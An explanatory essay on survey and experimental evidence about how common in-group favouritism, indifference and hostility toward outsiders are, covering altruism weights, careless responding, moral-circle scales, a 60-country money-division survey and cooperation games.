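# How common indifference and hostility toward outsiders are among human beings

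## What it means to say that a value is common

Psychologists call the people someone thinks of as "us" their in-group and the people they think of as "them" their out-group. Most people treat the two differently. But caring little about outsiders, not caring about them at all, and wanting them to be worse off are separate attitudes with very different frequencies, so no single number can measure how common all three are. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, asked people in 60 countries to divide money between someone socially close and someone more distant, and about two-thirds favoured the closer person. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, asked Americans about particular acts of partisan violence, and the median of their estimates of support was 2.9 percent. A careless journalist could report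 either figure as the share of people who are "against outsiders".

In-group favouritism means giving one's own group more weight than strangers. It does not require ill will. For example, parents who feed their own children first do not want the neighbours' children to starve. Indifference means giving strangers' welfare no weight. Out-group hostility means wanting members of another group to be worse off because they belong to it. An indifferent ruler who wants a dam may flood a valley full of strangers, but will choose an empty valley if the dam costs the same there, while a hostile ruler will prefer the inhabited one. This difference would matter a great deal in anyone who controlled powerful AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work that political, economic and military power depends on.

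### A scale from concern to hostility

Economists describe what a person wants with a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes from worse to better by that person's lights. Cappelen and colleagues use this one:

U = u(x_self) + a_1·u(x_1) + a_2·u(x_2) + …

Here x_self is what the person has, and x_1, x_2 and so on are what other people have. The function u converts money into welfare. It rises more slowly as money grows, since a hundred dollars do more for a poor person than for a rich one. Each a is an altruism weight, which measures how much that person's welfare counts in the choice. Cappelen and colleagues have positive weights in mind, but the formula also works with weights of zero or below.

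For small sums between people of equal means, the weight also shows how much someone would pay to help or harm a stranger. Someone who gives a stranger a weight of 0.2 would pay up to 20 cents for the stranger to gain a dollar, and someone who gives a weight of zero would pay nothing. At −0.05, the person would pay up to five cents for the stranger to *lose* a dollar. This is spite in the strict sense, which means accepting a loss to make someone else worse off, with no other gain.

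Favouritism, then, means giving members of one's own groups more weight than strangers, and universalism means giving both the same weight. Neither depends on how much a person cares about others overall. Someone who gives friends a weight of 0.9 and strangers 0.3 shows favouritism, but would still do more for strangers than a universalist who gives everyone 0.1.

The standard way to measure the gap is a division task. Cappelen and colleagues' interviewers told respondents to imagine that they had $1,000, could keep none of it, and had to divide it between two people with the same standard of living, for instance a friend and a random stranger from the same country. Because the respondent keeps nothing, the respondent's own welfare drops out of the formula. Suppose that u is the natural logarithm, treat the sum as 1, and let s be the in-group member's share. The respondent wants to make a_G·ln(s)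 + a_S·ln(1 − s) as large as possible, where a_G is the weight on the in-group member and a_S the weight on the stranger. The best split is the one at which a further dollar would add the same weighted welfare on either side: a_G/s = a_S/(1 − s). Rearranged, that gives

s = a_G / (a_G + a_S).

| Weight on in-group member | Weight on stranger | In-group member's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% |
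| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |

If the weight on the stranger is negative, the fraction no longer makes sense (0.4 and −0.2 would give the in-group member 200 percent), but the respondent would clearly give the in-group member all the money. Each dollar taken from the stranger pleases the respondent both as a gain for the in-group member and as a loss for the stranger.

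Division tasks therefore cannot distinguish indifference from hostility, since both leave the stranger with nothing. They also cannot distinguish people who care a lot about everyone equally from people who care little about everyone equally. As Cappelen and colleagues note, the overall level of altruism has no effect on their measure, which suits their purpose. *Moral Universalism* (Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann, 2021), which developed the task in the United States, found that universalists gave more to global charities and less to local churches, while their total giving was, if anything, slightly lower. The task measures whom people help, so it is nearly useless for counting people who help nobody.

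A respondent who splits the money 100 to 0 may still give the stranger some weight. The formula assumes that u is logarithmic. If a respondent instead thinks that a dollar does equal good wherever it lands, u is a straight line, and weights of 0.40 and 0.39 are enough to send the whole sum to the in-group member. An even split is ambiguous too, because some people dislike unequal outcomes and others click the middle of the slider to finish quickly. Enke and colleagues found that nearly 70 percent of their respondents divided money evenly between two random strangers even when doing so shrank the total. Only 27 percent of decisions between an in-group member and a stranger were even, so people mostly set aside a dislike of inequality when a friend or neighbour is involved. Careless clicking does not seem to explain the even splits either, since fast respondents were no more universalist than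 slow ones. Enke and colleagues concede that social norms may still account for part of what they measure.

### Wanting and doing

A value is something a person wants for its own sake. Behaviour is a loose guide to people's values because it also depends on what they fear, what the law forbids, what they are used to and what they believe. A man who wants the family next door driven out may do nothing because the police would come. Another man, who has no such wish, may join a mob because everyone is watching, or because he has heard that the family poisoned the well.

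Counts of violent acts leave out people who approve of violence but don't commit it. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, a nationally representative American survey, found that most people who endorsed political violence were unwilling to engage in it themselves. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* likewise treats the link between attitude and act as real but far from fixed. This weakens an argument that Westwood and colleagues make in passing. They find polls showing wide support for political violence hard to reconcile with its rarity in the United States (48 incidents in 2019, against some 1.2 million violent crimes). But the threat of prison deters people who approve of violence too, so the rarity of the acts is only modest evidence about how many people wish for them.

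Kind acts are no clearer as evidence of a person's values. Cappelen and colleagues found that respondents who split evenly between the in-group and outsiders were about 6 percentage points more likely to report having helped a stranger in the past month than respondents who kept everything for the in-group. The researchers did not expect a strong relationship, because helping also depends on how much a person cares about others overall and how often they encounter strangers in need.

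Beliefs are the hardest thing to separate from values. Someone may favour friends only because they seem to be better people. Cappelen and colleagues tested this by telling some respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good. The allocations hardly changed, so beliefs about who deserves more seem to explain little of the favouritism in their data. Researchers seldom run the same check on hostility, though it is needed there too. Someone who wants a group crushed because they think it is about to attack would drop the wish on learning that no attack was coming, unlike someone who wants the group to suffer for its own sake.

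Nobody in these surveys received the $1,000, so respondents may have been more generous than they would be with real money. Enke and colleagues had 273 online workers make both hypothetical and paid divisions, a week apart. The two correlated at about 0.50 after a correction for measurement error. Among 79 people who made the paid divisions twice, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.45. Hypothetical questions therefore do about as well as paid ones, though neither measures an individual very reliably.

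### Where the line falls

Altruism weights vary continuously, as do scores on questionnaires for traits such as callousness and sadism, so any claim that "x percent of people are like this" depends on where someone sets the cut-off. In the 60-country survey, 6 percent of respondents gave everything to the in-group every time, and 17 percent gave the more distant person a fifth or less. Either is a fair description of strong favouritism, but the second makes it look nearly three times as common.

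The share of people at the extreme end of a distribution is sensitive to the cut-off and to small shifts in the whole population. Suppose the weight people give to strangers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. About 2 percent of people fall below zero, 7 percent below 0.05 and 16 percent below 0.1. If the mean drops to 0.15, the share below zero rises from about 2 percent to about 7 percent, although the typical person has barely changed.

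Hostility is easier to define than callousness because the altruism scale has a real boundary at zero, where wishing someone well turns into wishing them ill, while no questionnaire score marks where callousness begins. In practice no survey can distinguish a weight of 0.01 from one of −0.01, but the difference matters little, since neither person would give up more than a cent to help or harm someone by a dollar.

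Researchers also draw lines, without quite meaning to, when they code answers. One much-used American question asks how far violence by the respondent's own party is justified, with five answers from "not at all" to "a great deal", and analysts have counted everything from "a little" upward as support. Respondents draw lines too when they interpret a question. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State's democracy institute, IDEA, describes a survey led by Ryan Kennedy that used AI to probe people's answers further. Kennedy's article in TribLive reports that almost 15 percent said violence could sometimes be justified, but many of them were thinking of the American Revolution or the French Resistance. Only about 3 percent had the present-day United States in mind.

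### Flattering answers and careless ones

People shade their survey answers to look decent. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias, and it should make indifference and hostility look rarer than they are. Cappelen and colleagues say that they cannot rule it out, but they worry about it less because they mainly compare people and countries, and a distortion that is equal everywhere doesn't affect those comparisons. It would still make an estimate of *how many* people are hostile wrong.

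Careless responding pushes the other way when the attitude is rare. *More than just noise* defines it as failing to read or properly process the questions, and distinguishes it from any wish to make a good impression. Its effect on a yes-or-no question is easy to write down. Let p be the true rate of agreement, c the share of respondents who answer carelessly, and g the rate at which careless respondents agree. Then

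observed share = (1 − c)·p + c·g.

If 1 percent of people hold an attitude, but 5 percent of respondents answer carelessly and 40 percent of those careless respondents agree with it, a survey will show 2.95 percent agreement (0.95 × 1 percent plus 0.4 × 5 percent). About two-thirds of the people who appear to hold the attitude do not. The same carelessness would raise a true 30 percent only to 30.5 percent. Careless answers are therefore a serious problem when estimating how many people are sadists, though pollsters can mostly ignore them in elections.

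Solving the formula for the true rate gives p = (observed − c·g)/(1 − c), but c and g are guesses. With 5 percent of respondents careless, an observed rate of 3 percent implies a true rate of about 2 percent if g is 20 percent, about half a percent if g is 50 percent, and zero if g is 60 percent.

Westwood and colleagues used the same equation on political violence. In one of their studies, 31 percent of respondents could not name the state where the event they had just read about took place. If all of those people picked at random among five answers, four of which count as support, a survey would report 24.8 percent support in a country where nobody supported violence. Earlier estimates had a median of 18.5 percent, and Westwood and colleagues' estimate was 2.9 percent. The whole drop cannot be attributed to careless answers, because they also replaced "violence" in general with descriptions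 of specific assaults and murders, and a person can forget the name of a state and still mean the answer. Their upper bound, based on generous assumptions about disengaged respondents, is 6.86 percent. Kalmoe and Mason, the political scientists whose question produced the higher figures, object that the article plays down evidence in both teams' data that violent views depend on partisan context.

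The size of c depends heavily on how respondents are recruited. In a representative sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, as when researchers draw home addresses at random. Many online polls are instead "opt-in", meaning that people sign up through advertisements, often for small rewards. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, cite estimates of problematic respondents on opt-in panels that range from 4 to 7 percent up to 30 percent, and add that such respondents tend to answer "yes". They also examined a US government survey in which 4 percent of respondents claimed to have drunk or gargled diluted bleach. They repeated the survey on two samples of about 600 and 700 people, adding questions such as whether the respondent had ever suffered a fatal heart attack. Every report of swallowing household cleaner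 came from problematic respondents.

Surveys of hatred toward outsiders are open to the same error. In December 2023 an opt-in poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center (2024) put the same question to a panel recruited by random sampling of addresses and got 3 percent. If 3 percent is right, at least 17 or 18 percent of the poll's supposed young adults must have been bogus respondents, and more if some of those respondents disagreed with the statement. A share that high is more plausible given that 12 percent of under-30s in an earlier opt-in survey by Pew claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Even the 3 percent may be somewhat high, since Pew considers the wording ambiguous and people with no opinion sometimes agree with agree-or-disagree statements.

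Careless answers also distort questionnaires with many items, though less visibly. Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023), in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, show that when most people score near the bottom of a scale, careless respondents appear to have high scores. This is because random answers average out near the middle of the scale, well above most people's scores. The study was about psychiatric symptoms, but the same reasoning applies to any scale on which most people deny being cruel, where careless respondents would seem unusually cruel.

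Methods that correct for people's wish to look good can increase the error from careless answers. In the crosswise model, a method for sensitive questions, respondents read a sensitive statement alongside a harmless one whose frequency is known, such as a parent's birthday falling in certain months. They report only whether the two have the same answer, so no single reply reveals whether the sensitive statement is true of them, but the researcher can still calculate the overall rate. *More than random responding* explains that random replies pull the estimate toward 50 percent, so g in the formula becomes one half. If 5 percent of respondents are careless, a true rate of 1 percent is then estimated at about 3.5 percent. *Controlling social desirability bias* reports that some studies using the method found rates above zero for attributes that nobody in the sample could have had. Researchers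 have often judged such methods by whether they produce higher estimates of an undesirable trait than direct questions do, but careless answers would also produce higher estimates.

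## Whom people count as deserving moral concern

Psychologists usually describe moral concern using an image from the philosopher Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). In this image, each person draws a circle around the beings they think deserve moral concern. Singer argued that over history the circle has widened from kin and tribe toward all of humanity and other animals. His circle has one boundary, and the first psychological experiments on the idea also treated each being as either inside or outside it.

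People commonly care about strangers but care more about their own children, so a single boundary cannot describe their moral concern. Graham (2017) suggests that most people feel pulled both toward favouring those close to them and toward extending concern as far as they can, and that they differ greatly in how they resolve this conflict. Children seem to develop these gradations with age. In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018) had 151 children aged 4 to 10 place 24 pictures of people, animals, plants and objects on a mat, with rings for things they cared about a lot, a little and not at all. Younger and older children showed about the same amount of concern overall, but the younger ones more often chose one of the extremes.

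### Thirty entities in four zones

Charlie Crimston and colleagues published the Moral Expansiveness Scale in 2016 to measure degrees of moral concern. Respondents place 30 entities in four zones according to how much concern they think each deserves. Entities in the inner circle deserve the highest concern, and the respondent feels obliged to ensure their welfare. Those in the outer circle deserve moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation. Those at the fringes deserve minimal concern, with no obligation. For those outside the boundary, any concern would be "extreme or nonsensical". Each entity scores 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, from the inner circle outward, so totals run from 0 to 90.

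Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Moral expansiveness short form*, tested the scale on 518 Americans from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About half of them rated all 30 entities, with these results:

| Category | Entities | Mean (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | family member, close friend, partner | 2.90 |
| In-group | fellow citizen, neighbour, co-worker | 2.06 |
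| Revered | charity worker, national leader, soldier | 1.90 |
| Marginalised | person with an intellectual disability, LGBT+ person, refugee | 1.79 |
| Out-group | person of another religion, supporter of the opposing party, foreigner | 1.54 |
| Environment | old-growth forest, coral reef, national park | 1.36 |
| More sentient animals | dolphin, chimpanzee, cow | 1.30 |
| Less sentient animals | fish, chicken, bee | 1.16 |
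| Plants | apple tree, rose bush, redwood | 1.05 |
| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 0.46 |

The average respondent placed foreigners and other outsiders about halfway between the fringes and the outer circle of moral concern, a little below stigmatised groups such as refugees. Villains came last by a wide margin, with less than half the moral standing of plants.

The other half of the sample took a short form with one entity from each category. It leaves out refugees, terrorists and national leaders, whom people tend to view according to their politics. On the full scale, conservatives had somewhat smaller moral circles than liberals (correlations of −0.25 for economic and −0.18 for social conservatism), but on the short form the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. So the apparent difference between left and right depends partly on which entities a researcher lists.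 Individual scores also change over time. When 307 people repeated the short form after five weeks, their two scores correlated at 0.61.

Moral expansiveness scores are only loosely related to behaviour, and most of the behaviour is hypothetical. Crimston and colleagues asked respondents to weigh pairs of policies, such as having the world's best hospitals at home against ending slavery abroad. They also asked how many people, animals or trees an evil dictator would have to threaten before the respondent would die in their place. Full-scale scores correlated at 0.31 with favouring human needs abroad and at 0.24 with self-sacrifice, so they account for a tenth or less of the differences between people. *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self* reports a similarly modest correlation of 0.23 between moral expansiveness and a general disposition to feel compassion.

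Each child in the study received six stickers and could leave some for children who might get none. Expressed concern for human beings other than villains weakly predicted giving (0.17, after allowing for age), but concern across all 24 entities did not reliably predict it. Girls expressed more concern than boys, but boys gave away slightly more stickers, a difference just short of statistical significance.

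### Countries and individuals

Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, gave the full scale to 6,665 people in 36 countries. The mean score was 45.93 out of 90, with a standard deviation of 13.2. Only about 4 percent of the variance lay between countries, so a person's nationality barely helps predict how wide their moral concern is. If scores follow a bell curve, two random people from the same country would differ by about 14.6 points on average, and two from anywhere in the sample by about 14.9.

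This probably understates the differences between whole societies, because the respondents came from university pools and were 22 years old on average. Students in Nigeria and Poland may resemble each other more than Nigerians and Poles in general do. National wealth, democracy and homicide rates did not predict scores, though 41 samples are few to detect such effects. Within countries, people who trusted others more had slightly larger circles, and people who saw a wide gap between rich and poor had slightly smaller ones. Kirkland and colleagues say these correlations cannot show causation.

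A total score also does not show whom a person cares about. A respondent who put family, friends, and every animal, plant and landscape in the inner circle, and every other human being outside the boundary, would score 45, almost exactly the international average. The three out-group entities contribute at most 9 of the 90 points, less than one standard deviation, so two countries can have similar totals but quite different attitudes to foreigners.

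A Chinese project offers better evidence about outsiders in particular. The sociologist Fei Xiaotong compared Chinese social ties to the ripples from a stone thrown into a lake, which weaken with distance from the self. In *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the scale to 18 types of people and ran four studies on young Chinese adults. In the first, with 301 participants, family and close friends averaged 2.86. Fellow citizens, colleagues and respected figures averaged 2.23. Foreigners, refugees, gay people, people with a mental illness and similar groups averaged 1.57, and villains 0.18. American participants ranked people in much the same order and gave the nearest equivalents of the third group a similar average, about 1.67.

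Zhao and colleagues mainly studied identification with all humanity, meaning how close people feel to others anywhere in the world and how much they care about them. They compared it with the gap between a person's score for family and close friends and their score for outsiders. People who identified more with humanity had smaller gaps in all three survey studies (correlations of −0.37, −0.27 and −0.25). In the first study, the gap was smaller because they showed more concern for outsiders, and no less for family. Zhao and colleagues take this to suggest that concern can grow without anyone receiving less. They may be right, but nearly everyone gave family close to the maximum score, so there was little variation in those scores that could correlate with anything.

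In their third study, an experiment, 76 people saw a picture of the Earth with a text about the human family, and 75 saw a blank white image with a text about that image. The gap averaged 1.20 in the first group and 1.58 in the second, a large effect for a short reading. Part of the effect may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped for, since they had just answered a question about how to uphold the human family. The measure also performed worse in this study than in the others. Zhao and colleagues used factor analysis to check that the entities clustered into the same four groups each time. One standard index of fit, for which researchers usually want at least 0.90, was 0.947 and 0.934 in the second and fourth studies but 0.866 in this one. The problem was greatest in the inner circle, which consists of only two entities and supplies half of the gap. The evidence for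 the ranking of groups is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the experimental effect.

### The heat maps

The best-known pictures of moral circles come from *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019). In one study, 131 Americans divided 100 "moral units" among 16 categories, ranging from immediate family through friends, compatriots and all people on all continents to mammals, alien life, rocks and "all things in existence". The categories did not overlap, so units given to mammals did not also count toward relatives. Conservatives gave a larger share to humans (a correlation of 0.32), while liberals divided their units more evenly between humans and everything else.

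A fixed budget forces people to take from one category to give to another. Waytz and colleagues therefore let another 263 people hand out as many units as they liked, and the totals ranged from 10 to 10^53. Liberals and conservatives did not differ reliably in the total they gave, and the correlation between conservatism and the share given to humans fell to 0.14.

The heat maps come from a separate task, in which the 131 respondents clicked on the ring that best represented the extent of their moral circle. One map shows where the 64 liberals clicked, and the other shows where the 36 conservatives clicked. The liberals' clicks lie further out. According to Big Think, the maps give the impression that liberals care about rocks, aliens and amoebae while ignoring the people near them. PsyPost reports that right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security have used the maps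 to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own friends and family.

That reading misunderstands the task. According to Know Your Meme's *Moral Circles Heatmap*, participants were told that each ring included all the smaller ones, so someone who clicked on "all living things" had also included their own family. A click marks the outer limit of a person's concern and doesn't show where that concern is strongest. The original caption is misleading because it describes the maps as showing the "highest moral allocation".

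Other results in the same article also count against the popular reading. Among 3,364 visitors to a research website, conservatism correlated with love of family at only 0.065, which Waytz and colleagues call exceedingly small. Splitting the 100 units equally among the 16 categories would still give each family member far more than each stranger. Each category would get 6.25 units, which is more than one unit per person for a family of five and less than a billionth of a unit per person for eight billion people. Liberals and conservatives do differ in how they feel about distant people, though. In a sample of 14,178 people, mostly liberals, conservatism correlated at −0.34 with identification with all humanity and at 0.28 with identification with one's country.

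### Small circles and ill will

The zones of the scale describe how obliged a respondent feels to look after someone. Most people regard the duty not to harm as separate and much stricter. A man who places foreigners in the outer circle may therefore give nothing to famine relief abroad, yet never hurt a foreigner or vote for anyone who promised to. Distance seems to weaken the prohibition on harm a little, without necessarily removing it. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm in Seoul and Los Angeles* reports that people judged harmful acts less wrong when the acts were far away in space or time, to a roughly similar degree in both cities.

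A respondent who places foreigners outside the moral boundary may be indifferent to them or may want them driven out. The lowest score is zero, so both attitudes produce the same answer, just as both would lead someone to keep all the money when asked to divide it with a stranger. To distinguish them, the scale would need a fifth zone for those the respondent wants to be worse off.

The score does not distinguish hostility from indifference. A woman who puts 27 of the 30 entities in the inner circle and leaves only the murderer, the terrorist and the child molester outside scores 81, far above the average, whether or not she wants those three to suffer terribly. Many people place such villains outside. On the short form, the murderer's mean was 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.98. Because the only possible answers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, these figures imply that between 54 and 65 percent of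 respondents put him outside. Presumably some of them want him to suffer and others merely feel that they owe him nothing.

In the first study by Zhao and colleagues, people who identified more strongly with all humanity were no more concerned about villains (a correlation of −0.01). This matters because people disagree about who the villains are. Someone who comes to believe that a religious minority are murderers may go from having little concern for the whole group to having none, while caring as much as ever about everybody else.

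Circle placements give a rough upper limit on how common hostility is. People who want members of other religions to be worse off would mostly place them outside the boundary, a score of zero, as would people who are merely indifferent. On the short form, "Somebody with different religious beliefs" had a mean of 1.72 and a standard deviation of 0.81. At most 17 percent of respondents can have answered zero, and the real share is probably well below that, because it would reach 17 percent only if nobody had chosen the fringes. Careless answers cannot have affected the result much, since the same respondents gave a family member 2.98 on average and random clicking would have produced 1.5. The limit applies to paid online workers in the United States, who do not represent Americans in general, and some hostile respondents may have chosen a kinder answer than the one they believed.

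## How much more weight people give to their own group

Moral circles show who people think deserves more concern, but not how much more. Someone who puts a friend in the inner circle and a foreigner in the outer one might give the friend slightly more of a windfall, or nearly all of it. Division tasks measure this gap by asking people to split money. Cappelen and colleagues ran the widest study of this kind so far as part of the 2020 Gallup World Poll, with 63,788 respondents in 60 countries that hold about 85 percent of the world's population. Gallup reached most of them by dialling random telephone numbers, so they represent humanity much better than the students and online workers in most research on moral circles.

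### Three decisions each

Each respondent divided the money three times. In two of the decisions, they divided it between a random stranger from their own country and someone closer, who could be a relative, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion or someone of the same ethnic background. Each respondent got two of these five at random. In the other decision, they divided the money between a random stranger from their own country and a random person from anywhere in the world. Outside the United States, the researchers scaled the $1,000 to national income.

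Interviewers asked half of the respondents what they would give, and the other half what they would give if they did what they thought was morally right. Some respondents in the second half also got the instruction about equally good recipients.

On average, respondents gave the closer person about 63 percent of the money. By the formula for altruism weights, a respondent who splits the money this way gives the closer person about 1.7 times the stranger's weight (0.634 divided by 0.366). The formula uses a logarithm, which assumes that doubling what someone has halves the value of their next dollar. If doubling it cuts that value to a quarter instead, the same split implies a ratio of 3.

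The formula also leaves out what the recipients already own. If each of them has $10,000 and the respondent takes this into account, the ratio of the weights is 10,634 to 10,366, a difference of less than 3 percent. Most people probably think only about sharing the windfall, so 1.7 is the more natural reading, but it is rough.

### The spread between people

Respondents varied widely around the average. About 60 percent gave the closer person more but not everything, about 26 percent split the money equally every time, 7 percent gave the stranger slightly more, and 6 percent always gave the closer person everything. For the 17 percent who gave the more distant person a fifth or less, the logarithmic formula implies a ratio of at least 4.

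Half of all decisions were equal splits, and 15 percent left the stranger with nothing. If each person's three decisions were unrelated, about 12 percent of people would have split equally all three times, and about 0.3 percent would have given the stranger nothing all three times. The actual shares were 26 and 6 percent, so favouritism seems to be partly a stable trait, although some respondents may simply have repeated their previous answer. Enke and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the United States, where they asked people to divide both money and points for trust. Differences between respondents accounted for 31 percent of the variation in those answers, and the identity of the in-group for only 8 percent.

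How much people favour an in-group still depends on which group it is. Respondents gave a family member 22 percent more than they gave someone of the same religion. Favouritism was strongest toward family in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends came second in 42. Respondents also gave more to neighbours than to people who shared only their religion or ethnic background, most of whom they would never have met.

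Nationality is an exception to this preference for people one knows, because people favoured compatriots over foreigners even when both were strangers. In averages across countries, unknown compatriots received 38.1 percent when the alternative was someone from one of the five closer groups, and unknown foreigners received 37.5 percent when the alternative was an unknown compatriot. The two preferences were therefore about equally strong.

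The average share given to the more distant person ranged from about 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia. This means people gave the closer person about 2.8 times as much weight as the more distant one in the first three countries, and about 1.2 times as much in Ethiopia. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and, to some extent, Western Europe were relatively universalist, while East Asia, South Asia and Eastern Europe were less so. But a respondent's country explained only 8.4 percent of the variation between individuals. Some of the remaining variation must be measurement error, because three answers given over the telephone can't measure a person's values precisely.

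### Who favours their own group most

Older people and men favour their own groups somewhat more, in both rich and poor countries. An 80-year-old respondent gave the more distant person about 4.7 percentage points less than a 20-year-old did, and men gave 2.1 points less than women. People in the top two-fifths of their country's incomes also gave slightly less, as did people with a religious affiliation (by 1.2 points). These gaps are all small compared with the differences between individuals of the same age and sex.

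The relationship of education and city life to universalism varies between countries. Based on earlier research on rich Western populations, Cappelen and colleagues predicted that graduates and city dwellers would be more universalist. This was true in Western countries, but in low- and middle-income countries both groups were less universalist than their compatriots. In rich countries outside the West, such as Japan and South Korea, a degree made no clear difference. Either education changes people differently in different places, or the kinds of people who get it differ from place to place.

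Universalists were more likely to support immigration, aid for the poor abroad and a weaker military, but these links appeared largely in rich countries and were about twice as strong in the West as in other rich countries. The links were also modest, with splitting equally rather than giving the distant person nothing going with a shift of 0.06 to 0.17 points on a four-point scale of agreement.

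Wealth does not make countries more universalist either. Some cultural psychologists had expected rich Western nations to stand out for their impartiality, but the correlation between universalism and income per head was slightly negative (−0.24, and not quite statistically significant). Other national characteristics do better:

| National characteristic | Correlation with universalism | After adjusting for income per head |
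|---|---|---|
| Extra trust in one's own circle over outsiders | −0.41 | −0.64 |
| Tight kinship networks among ancestors | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Marriage between cousins | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Irrigation farming among ancestors | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Democracy | 0.22 | 0.42 |

One theory behind several of these rows is that people learn to care about whoever they depend on. Where relatives farm and trade together, loyalty to kin is useful. Irrigation makes loyalty to neighbours useful too, because nobody can maintain a large network of channels alone. The theory includes Christianity because the medieval Western Church broke up extended families by restricting marriage between relatives. The correlations fit this account, but countries that differ in kinship also differ in many other ways, and Cappelen and colleagues do not claim to have identified a cause.

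The researchers also averaged each respondent's country's democracy score, which runs from 0 to 10, over the respondent's lifetime. In some countries the young have spent more of their lives under democracy than the old, and in others less, so the researchers could compare generations while controlling for both age and country. Each extra point in this lifetime average went with 0.38 percentage points more for the distant person. By that estimate, a lifetime at the top of the scale rather than the bottom would add 3.8 percentage points.

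A comparison of 2,741 migrants living in the same countries gave broadly similar results. Migrants from more democratic countries treated strangers in their new country more like members of their own groups, but they were not detectably more generous to foreigners.

Cappelen and colleagues call this evidence tentative, with good reason. They did not plan the analysis before seeing the data. Whatever brought democracy to a generation may also have changed its schools and newspapers. Migrants who leave a dictatorship may never have shared the values typical there. The comparison of generations is also not statistically significant in the original data, before the researchers corrected some answers they believe were recorded in reverse.

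### Reversed answers and disputed instructions

In 11 percent of decisions, the closer person received less than half. The researchers suspected that respondents or interviewers had often mixed up the two recipients, though some people may prefer strangers to their friends. They checked against the question about helping a stranger in the past month. Among people who gave the stranger half or less, those who gave more were more likely to have helped. Among people who gave the stranger more than half, the pattern reversed, and those who gave the most were the least likely to have helped. Swapped answers would produce this reversal, whereas random mistakes would have produced no relationship between giving and helping.

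The researchers therefore flipped the answers of 4,328 respondents, 6.8 percent of the sample, so that 20 percent for the friend became 80 percent. They flipped answers only for people who gave the stranger at least half in every decision and more than half in at least half of their decisions. Most of the findings hold without this correction. An alternative method, which drops these respondents along with randomly chosen counterparts on the other side of the scale, gives nearly identical results.

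The correction affects the estimate of how many people are extreme more than it affects the average. The most common pattern among the flipped respondents was to give everything to the more distant person every time, so the correction turned them into people who always gave everything to the closer person. Some of the 6 percent who always left the stranger with nothing must have entered that category this way. The researchers flipped 5.6 percent of decisions, and each flip can change a share by at most 100 percentage points, so the closer person's average share would be at least about 58 percent without any flips.

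Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, raise a different problem with the American survey by Enke and colleagues, which told respondents to assume that everyone had the same income. A given income buys far more in Ethiopia than in the United States, so a respondent might send extra money to the American only to even out what each could buy. Two people with equal incomes may also own very different amounts of property. The 60-country survey largely avoids both problems because its interviewers specified the same standard of living.

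The effect of social rank is harder to remove. As Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne point out, an income of $20,000 puts someone near the bottom in the United States and near the top in Uganda. A respondent who imagines a struggling compatriot and a foreigner who is well off by local standards may favour the compatriot out of sympathy for the underdog, which would make people look more nationalistic than they are. But respondents who try to imagine a foreigner living as well as they do may picture a Canadian rather than a Ugandan, and this would make them look less nationalistic than they are.

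Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne also object that the "stranger" often belongs to the in-group. About 70 percent of Americans are Christian, so a Christian who divides money between a fellow Christian and a random American is usually dividing it between two Christians. Suppose she gives Christians twice the weight of other people. The random American then has an expected weight of 1.7 (0.7 × 2 plus 0.3 × 1), and the fellow Christian receives 54 percent of the money (2 divided by 3.7). If she knew the other person was not a Christian, the fellow Christian would receive 67 percent.

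The 60-country survey has the same flaw, because its stranger was a random compatriot who might share the participant's religion or ethnic background. The survey therefore probably understates religious and ethnic favouritism, especially in countries where nearly everyone shares a religion or ethnic background. Part of the difference between loyalty to family and loyalty to one's religion may come from the wording. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne propose specifying that the stranger does not belong to the group, but they concede that nobody yet knows whether better instructions would change the results.

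### Favouritism in games with a personal cost

Division tasks cost the respondent nothing, whereas participants in cooperation games decide how much of their own money to give up, and researchers often pay them according to their choices. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined earlier experiments and found that people cooperated more with members of their own group, with an average effect of d = 0.32. The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If contributions follow bell curves, a d of 0.32 means that a randomly chosen contribution to an in-group partner would exceed a randomly chosen one to an out-group partner about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no favouritism. Favouritism was about as strong with real money as with hypothetical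 money.

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports on a game played by 18,411 people recruited online. Each participant had ten units, each worth two and a half minutes' pay at the average local wage, and chose how many to give to a partner who faced the same choice. The experimenters doubled whatever either of them gave. Two players who gave everything would end with twenty units each, rather than the ten they would have if both kept everything, but each player did better by keeping more. Participants played twelve times with different partners, some from their own country, some from a named foreign country, and some with no stated nationality.

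Participants gave more to compatriots than to the other partners (d = 0.22). At that effect size, a randomly chosen contribution to a compatriot would be larger than a randomly chosen contribution to another partner about 56 percent of the time. National effects ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. All 42 were positive, and 39 were statistically significant. The stakes were mostly hypothetical, but Romano and colleagues paid real money to a random share of participants in Brazil, India and Poland, and payment made no detectable difference to favouritism there.

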